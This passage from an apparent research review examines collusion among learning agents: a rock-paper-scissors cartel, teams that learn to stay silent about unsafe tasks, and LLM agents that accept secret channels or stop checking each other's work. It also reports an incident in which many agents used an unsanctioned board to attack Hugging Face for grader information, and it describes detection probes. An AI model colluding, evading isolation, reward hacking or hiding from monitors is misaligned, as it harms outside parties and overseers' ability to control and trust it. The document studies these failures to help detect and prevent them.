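Mahran, Gamal and colleagues (2026) used even simpler information in *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters*, which simulates quadcopters that have to meet at one point. Each quadcopter observes its own velocity and the relative positions and velocities of two neighbours, but receives no policies, action probabilities or learned messages. A neighbour's velocity may partly replace a fingerprint, since it indicates where the neighbour will be a moment later.

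Mahran and colleagues trained three agents and compared them with a central controller in ten runs. The agents met after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 under the central controller. The final position errors were 1 and 7 millimetres respectively. But with only three agents, each agent's two neighbours were the rest of the group, so every agent knew where all the others were. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about control with limited communication.

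A better test applied the same three networks to larger groups without further training. The agents in this test were moving points rather than fully simulated quadcopters.

| Agents | Mean time until the group settled | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 minutes | 0.001 m |
| 20 | 0.94 minutes | 0.012 m |
| 50 | 4.23 minutes | 0.053 m |
| 100 | 12.52 minutes | 0.160 m |

The agents still came together, even in groups of 250, but doubling the group from 50 to 100 agents roughly tripled the time they needed. Information travels slowly because each agent has only two links. In a ring of 100 agents, it has to pass through 50 links to reach the opposite side.

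The position error also grew because agents can be close to their neighbours while the group is still spread out. If neighbours were one centimetre apart, agents on opposite sides of the ring could be up to 50 centimetres apart. Each agent's reward would still be nearly perfect, because it depends only on the agent's own neighbourhood. Mahran and colleagues could detect the difference because they also measured each agent's distance from the centre of the whole group.

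## Since 2021: groups of agents that collude against rivals, rules or checks

Agents can also collude against someone outside their group. In 2021, Schlechtinger and colleagues trained two agents to exploit a third at rock-paper-scissors, and the pair's advantage lasted about 40 training episodes before fading. Researchers disagree about what counts as collusion, especially whether it requires communication. In a 2026 experiment, agents that could not communicate still learned to stay silent about unsafe work. Other recent studies found that agents built on language models accept secret channels and stop checking each other's work. None of these experiments tested policy fingerprints.

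### Two players against one

Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2021), in *Winning at Any Cost*, asked whether programs that set prices for competing sellers could learn to form a cartel. They simplified the question to a three-player game of rock-paper-scissors. A player that beats both others earns 2, and they lose 1 each. If two players beat the third, they earn 0.5 each and the third loses 1. Every other outcome is a tie worth 0, so the rewards always add up to zero.

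Two players can exploit the third by never choosing the same action. The table shows what the third player earns in two cases.

| The pair plays | Third plays rock | Third plays paper | Third plays scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock and rock | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Rock and paper | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.17 |

If the two players in the pair always choose different moves from each other, a third player that chooses at random loses an average of a sixth of a point per game. The pair shares the 50 points this player loses over an episode of 300 games. The pair must also be unpredictable, because if it plays rock and paper every time, the third player can always play paper and earn half a point per game.

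Each agent was a deep Q-learner that received a history of recent games as input. In the explicit mode, one member of the pair sent its chosen action to the other before the other moved, and the receiver had to learn what this extra input meant. In the implicit mode, the pair exchanged no messages, but each member's reward fell when the third agent won and rose when it didn't. Schlechtinger and colleagues trained the agents 30 times in each mode, for 100 episodes each time.

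With messages, the pair began to earn more than the third agent after about five episodes. For the next 30 or so episodes, the third agent rarely got the big 2-point win. After about 45 episodes, average rewards returned towards zero. Without messages, the pair's advantage was clearest between episodes 20 and 40, and then it also faded.

The experiment does not establish why the gains disappeared. Schlechtinger and colleagues believed other training settings could have prolonged them, but preferred a long-run balance because real firms can undercut a rival only so far before they hurt themselves. Alternatively, the third agent may have learned to predict the pair. When a player that chose at random replaced the third agent, the pair gained less in the first 40 episodes but did slightly better later, which fits this explanation because a random player cannot adapt.

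The message in the explicit mode was more useful than a policy fingerprint would have been, because it told the receiver the sender's actual choice before the receiver had to act. If a sender plays each of three actions equally often, its fingerprint is three equal numbers, and the receiver would still match its choice in one game out of three. The fingerprint would help only if the sender favoured some actions, and the third agent could learn this preference by watching.

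Schlechtinger and colleagues chose which two agents would collude and gave them either a private channel or a shared goal, so the collusion did not arise on its own. The researchers also trained three agents without any such help, and describe the action patterns that appeared after about 40 episodes as collusion among all three. This is doubtful, because the average reward was zero, as it would be if everyone played at random, and three players cannot all profit from a zero-sum game.

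As Schlechtinger and colleagues explain, European competition law generally lets a firm adapt to prices it observes. It forbids contact that discloses a firm's intended conduct to its competitors, if the purpose or effect is to distort competition. A pricing agent's action probabilities are information about its intended conduct, so competing sellers whose agents exchange them might break the law, although two traffic lights in one city can exchange theirs freely.

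### What counts as collusion?

Foxabbott and colleagues proposed a definition in 2023 based only on who gains and who loses. It compares two joint policies, π and π′. The agents in a group C, with at least two members, collude against a group of victims V if

U(π′) > U(π) for every member of C, and U(π′) < U(π) for every member of V

Here U is an agent's expected return. The definition requires neither secrecy nor intent. For a stronger form of collusion, both joint policies must also be equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

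*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended and benefits the colluders at others' expense. This coordination can be explicit, for example through messages, or tacit, for example through shared incentives.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that Foxabbott and colleagues' definition needs a known return for every agent. They instead let an outside party, such as the system's operator, decide which actions are harmful. They also require the colluders to have communicated, since otherwise they are merely coordinating. Communication can be indirect, through other agents or by observing what others did earlier.

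Applied to the blocked entry roads in Monaco, the three definitions give different answers.

| Definition | Requirement | Was Monaco collusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Foxabbott and colleagues | members gain, victims lose | only if drivers count as players |
| Ren and colleagues | secret coordination against the designer's rules | probably not |
| Rose and colleagues | communication and harmful joint action | yes |

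In the simulation, NeurComm's traffic lights shared one reward, so the only losers were the drivers, who were not treated as agents. If drivers count as players whose return falls as their travel time rises, the lights colluded against them.

The lights defeated the purpose of the system under Ren and colleagues' definition, but no rule prohibited long red phases. The lights also had no means of hiding their messages from the designers, although the hidden states were hard to interpret.

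The traffic lights communicated and their joint action harmed drivers, so they meet Rose and colleagues' working definition. Rose and colleagues would ideally also require that the messages caused the harm. Testing this in Monaco would mean cutting the messages between trained lights and seeing whether the entry roads stayed blocked.

The answers matter for monitoring. An operator who looks only for secret messages or broken rules would have found nothing wrong in Monaco.

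### A team that stays silent without an agreement

Earlier work had suggested that agents can coordinate against others without exchanging messages. Schlechtinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Tesauro and Kephart in which two firms using Q-learning arrived at prices above the competitive level. Such firms can still respond to each other's past prices, which Rose and colleagues would count as indirect communication.

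*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes a game in which each task has several witnesses, and a report from any one of them stops the task. All agents share one reward for completed tasks, whether safe or unsafe. A team trained on this reward alone learns never to report. An auditor then checks agents at random and penalizes those that stayed silent about unsafe tasks.

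Suppose one unsafe task is worth 1 point and has four witnesses, each with an expected fine of 0.375 for silence.

| Witnesses that report | Team's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 − 1.125 = −1.125 |
| 2 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.375 |
| 4 | 0 |

The team does best if every agent reports. But if no agent is reporting, the first to report leaves the team worse off, because the team loses the whole point and avoids only one fine. This resembles the A/B game, where two agents that favour B cannot reach the better outcome by switching one at a time.

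The problem is worst when all agents run on one network and so have the same probability p of staying silent. If the tasks are worth B in total, each has k witnesses, and the expected fines add up to D, the expected reward is

J(p) = B·pᵏ − D·p

The first term reflects that a task is completed only if all k witnesses stay silent. In the example, J(p) = p⁴ − 1.5p. Its slope at p = 1 is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so a small step away from silence lowers the reward. Training moves towards silence from any p above about 0.72 and towards reporting from any p below it. Reporting is the best policy when D exceeds B, but a silent team is sure to move away from silence only when D exceeds k·B, which is 4B here.

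Separate networks make the problem easier to solve. Suppose the auditor concentrates on one witness, so that its expected fine rises to 1.2 while the other three face 0.1 each, and the total is still 1.5. If the first witness has its own network, it learns to report, since a report costs 1 and saves 1.2. The task then no longer pays, so the others also report to avoid their small fines. If all four share one network, concentrating the fines changes nothing, because only the total affects p.

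"Shared policy" here means shared weights, as in Weng and Lee's prisoner's dilemma. The agents send each other nothing. Fingerprints would probably not help a silent team either. Even if an agent knew that the other three witnesses would almost certainly stay silent, it would lose 1 point by reporting and save only 0.375.

### How many teams learned to report?

Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with 64 agents, 128 tasks and 24 arrangements of witnesses, with four or eight witnesses per task. The agents first trained without audits until each reported only about once in 80,000 decisions. Once the audits began, the agents had to learn from rewards which situations were unsafe, while letting legitimate tasks go ahead. The table compares teams with the same audit budget. A run succeeded if fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones were completed.

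| Control of the agents | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, each agent draws its own action | 99.99% | 0 |
| One network per agent | 71.33% | 0 |
| Random groups, one network per group | 84.79% | 0 |
| Groups that separate witnesses of the same task | 51.20% | 9 |
| One network, one random draw for all agents | under 0.01% | 48 |

Separating the witnesses reduced unsafe completions by 33.59 percentage points compared with random groups of the same sizes (95% interval 21.03 to 45.13). Part of this advantage came from audits designed for the separated groups. The advantage shrank to 26.03 points when the random groups had audits designed for them, and to 4.78 when both audit budgets were also doubled. Even the separated groups usually failed, and eight of their nine successes came from one family of arrangements, with the witnesses in a ring.

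The location of the audits also mattered. In 24 further arrangements with separated witnesses, Casheekar and Tangirala compared different ways to allocate the same audit budget. When audits were chosen so that one group after another would learn to report, 57.41% of unsafe tasks were still completed, compared with 99.62% when audits were designed to make silence unprofitable for any coalition.

In the last row of the table, all agents act on one random draw, so either everyone reports or nobody does, and the team never experiences the harmful case in which only one agent reports. Some sharing between agents can therefore help them leave a bad joint policy. But sharing a random draw differs from sharing a policy, because two agents with the same action probabilities can still act differently. The common draw also changed how the agents explored and how large their updates were, so the experiment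 doesn't isolate why it worked.

The members of the silent team have no agreement, exchange no messages and do not know what the others do, so the team does not meet Rose and colleagues' definition of collusion, although an overseer might see the same result as in a conspiracy. Casheekar and Tangirala point out that cutting off communication would not prevent this kind of silence. The game is much simpler than a real organisation, because the auditor knows which situations are unsafe and one report stops all the reporter's tasks.

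### Language models that accept a secret channel

Some recent studies use agents controlled by large language models, which read their situation as text and write their next action. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether such agents would accept a chance to collude. In four-player games, they offered an agent either a private channel to one partner or secret strategic advice for both. The researchers told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool became active only if the chosen partner also agreed.

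Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the offer left out the unfairness and the hostile language, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the advice 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. Four newer models also refused openly unfair offers but accepted neutral ones.

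Zeng and Rudzicz then let four smaller models play with the tools. In a bluffing card game, players place cards face down and make a claim about them, which the next player can challenge. Members of an alliance with a private channel challenged 30.7% of claims, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other, and 80% revealed the sender's cards. In a version of Cleanup, the apple-gathering game that Jin and colleagues also used, players outside the alliance almost stopped earning points.

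This is clearer evidence of collusion than the rock-paper-scissors experiment, because the agents could refuse and they worked out the details themselves. However, the collusion still depended on someone offering them a channel, and the instructions told agents to maximise their survival and points. Without that instruction, one model, GPT-4.1, still always accepted the channel but accepted the secret advice only 14% of the time, down from 100%.

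Many models accepted less often when warned. When the offer explicitly raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted at most 16% of the time, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time. A warning is a weak safeguard, since someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to include one.

### Agents that stop checking each other's work

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, studied collusion against a check using a game designed by Shi and colleagues. Two language-model agents work through ten episodes. In each, both agents solve a task and then accept or reject the other's work. They may accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. But a log has thousands of characters, and each agent can send only about 1,000 per episode, so an agent that follows the rule must reject the work.

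After each verdict, the agent learns whether the work was correct and earns 10 points if its verdict was right. Untrained agents solve about 87% of their tasks, so accepting work without the log earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it, as the rule requires, earns 1.3. The agents keep notes from one episode to the next, and after learning several times that a rejection was wrong, they tend to write down a looser version of the rule.

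In the first episode, neither agent accepted without a log. Across all ten episodes, both agents of the untrained model Qwen3.6-27B accepted without one 65.0% of the time. Among the ten models that Shi and colleagues had tested on the same sequences of tasks, the rate ranged from 14% to 85%.

One apparent remedy is to penalise agents for accepting incorrect work. Luo and colleagues show that the necessary penalty depends on how good the agents are. If a verdict earns +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, the extra penalty λ for accepting incorrect work has to exceed

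λ = (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the other agent's work is correct. For p = 0.87 this is about 11, and for p = 0.95 it is 36. More capable agents therefore need a larger penalty.

PROVE's training reward depends on the evidence instead. Without the log, rejection earns 0 and acceptance earns −1, whether or not the work is correct. With the log, a correct verdict earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1. The method also rewards agents for solving their own tasks, because their work deteriorated without this reward. The agents still see the same misleading feedback, but training no longer reinforces their response to it.

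| | Untrained | Trained with PROVE |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Single verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The improvement held when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the message limit. It was smaller when agents could send the whole log. Acceptance without the whole log then fell only from 47.5% to 33.0% of verdicts, though in some of these cases the log had arrived nearly complete or in a slightly different format. The evaluation used ten new sequences of the same kinds of task, so it doesn't show how the training would carry over to other work.

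In a test with mixed pairs, an untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, even though its trained partner nearly always rejected. It broke the rule almost as often when it got nothing in return, so the untrained agents may not have been colluding. It seems more likely that each learned separately from the same bad feedback.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents from several of OpenAI's models took part in cybersecurity tests that were supposed to isolate them from one another. Many of them communicated anyway. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they used an unsanctioned "message board" to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research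 spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation.

Casheekar and Tangirala summarise METR's and OpenAI's August reports. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They believed that its servers might hold information about the program that graded their tests. Some agents declined to take part, but in the transcripts it reviewed, METR found none that tried to alert a human. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face made it public. The causes OpenAI listed included reward hacking, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

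Rose and colleagues use the incident to support their definition. No agent ended up worse off, so a definition that required a victim among the agents would not cover the harm to Hugging Face.

Nobody had planned the board as a channel, and OpenAI's agents wrote whatever they chose on it. In NeurComm, Chu and colleagues designed the channel, and training shaped the messages. OpenAI's agents also had separate tasks, while NeurComm's traffic lights trained on a common or overlapping reward. A light's fingerprint is five numbers with a fixed meaning, so it can't convey a plan or give another light a new goal. The incident shows that designers can't assume agents are isolated, but it isn't evidence about the effects of sharing action probabilities.

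### Detecting a colluding group

Ren and colleagues tried to detect colluders by their actions. They simulated a social network with 900 ordinary agents and 100 that worked together to spread false information. The language model GPT-4 periodically checked the agents' actions, and the simulation removed those that GPT-4 classified as malicious. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% by the tenth.

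These figures overstate how well detection worked, because 90% of the agents were ordinary at the start and a detector that never accused anyone would have been about 90% accurate. The share of malicious agents that GPT-4 caught also fell over time, because the survivors saw others disappear and began to imitate ordinary users. Removing agents limited the spread of false information, but less than putting a warning label on every false post, a measure that assumed perfect detection.

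To detect collusion, Rose and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations) on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They combined the probes' scores for all agents in a group and tested the detectors on games of blackjack, where colluders passed information through innocent-looking public signals. For each of four language models, the best detector ranked a colluding group above an honest one at least 99% of the time. A language model that read only the transcripts, guided by examples from the committee discussions, identified 11 of 20 colluding groups.

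The 99% figure comes from the best of several detectors for each model, and no single detector was best everywhere. An operator would have to choose one before knowing which kind of collusion to expect. The probes also worked only partly on collusion that arose without instructions. Such collusion is harder for any monitor to catch, since in one such environment the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

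An operator could in principle apply the same method to traffic lights, because they can inspect NeurComm's hidden states. But a probe needs labelled examples of both honest and colluding groups. To label examples from Monaco, the operator would first have had to notice the blocked roads, which a count of the waiting cars would have been enough to reveal.
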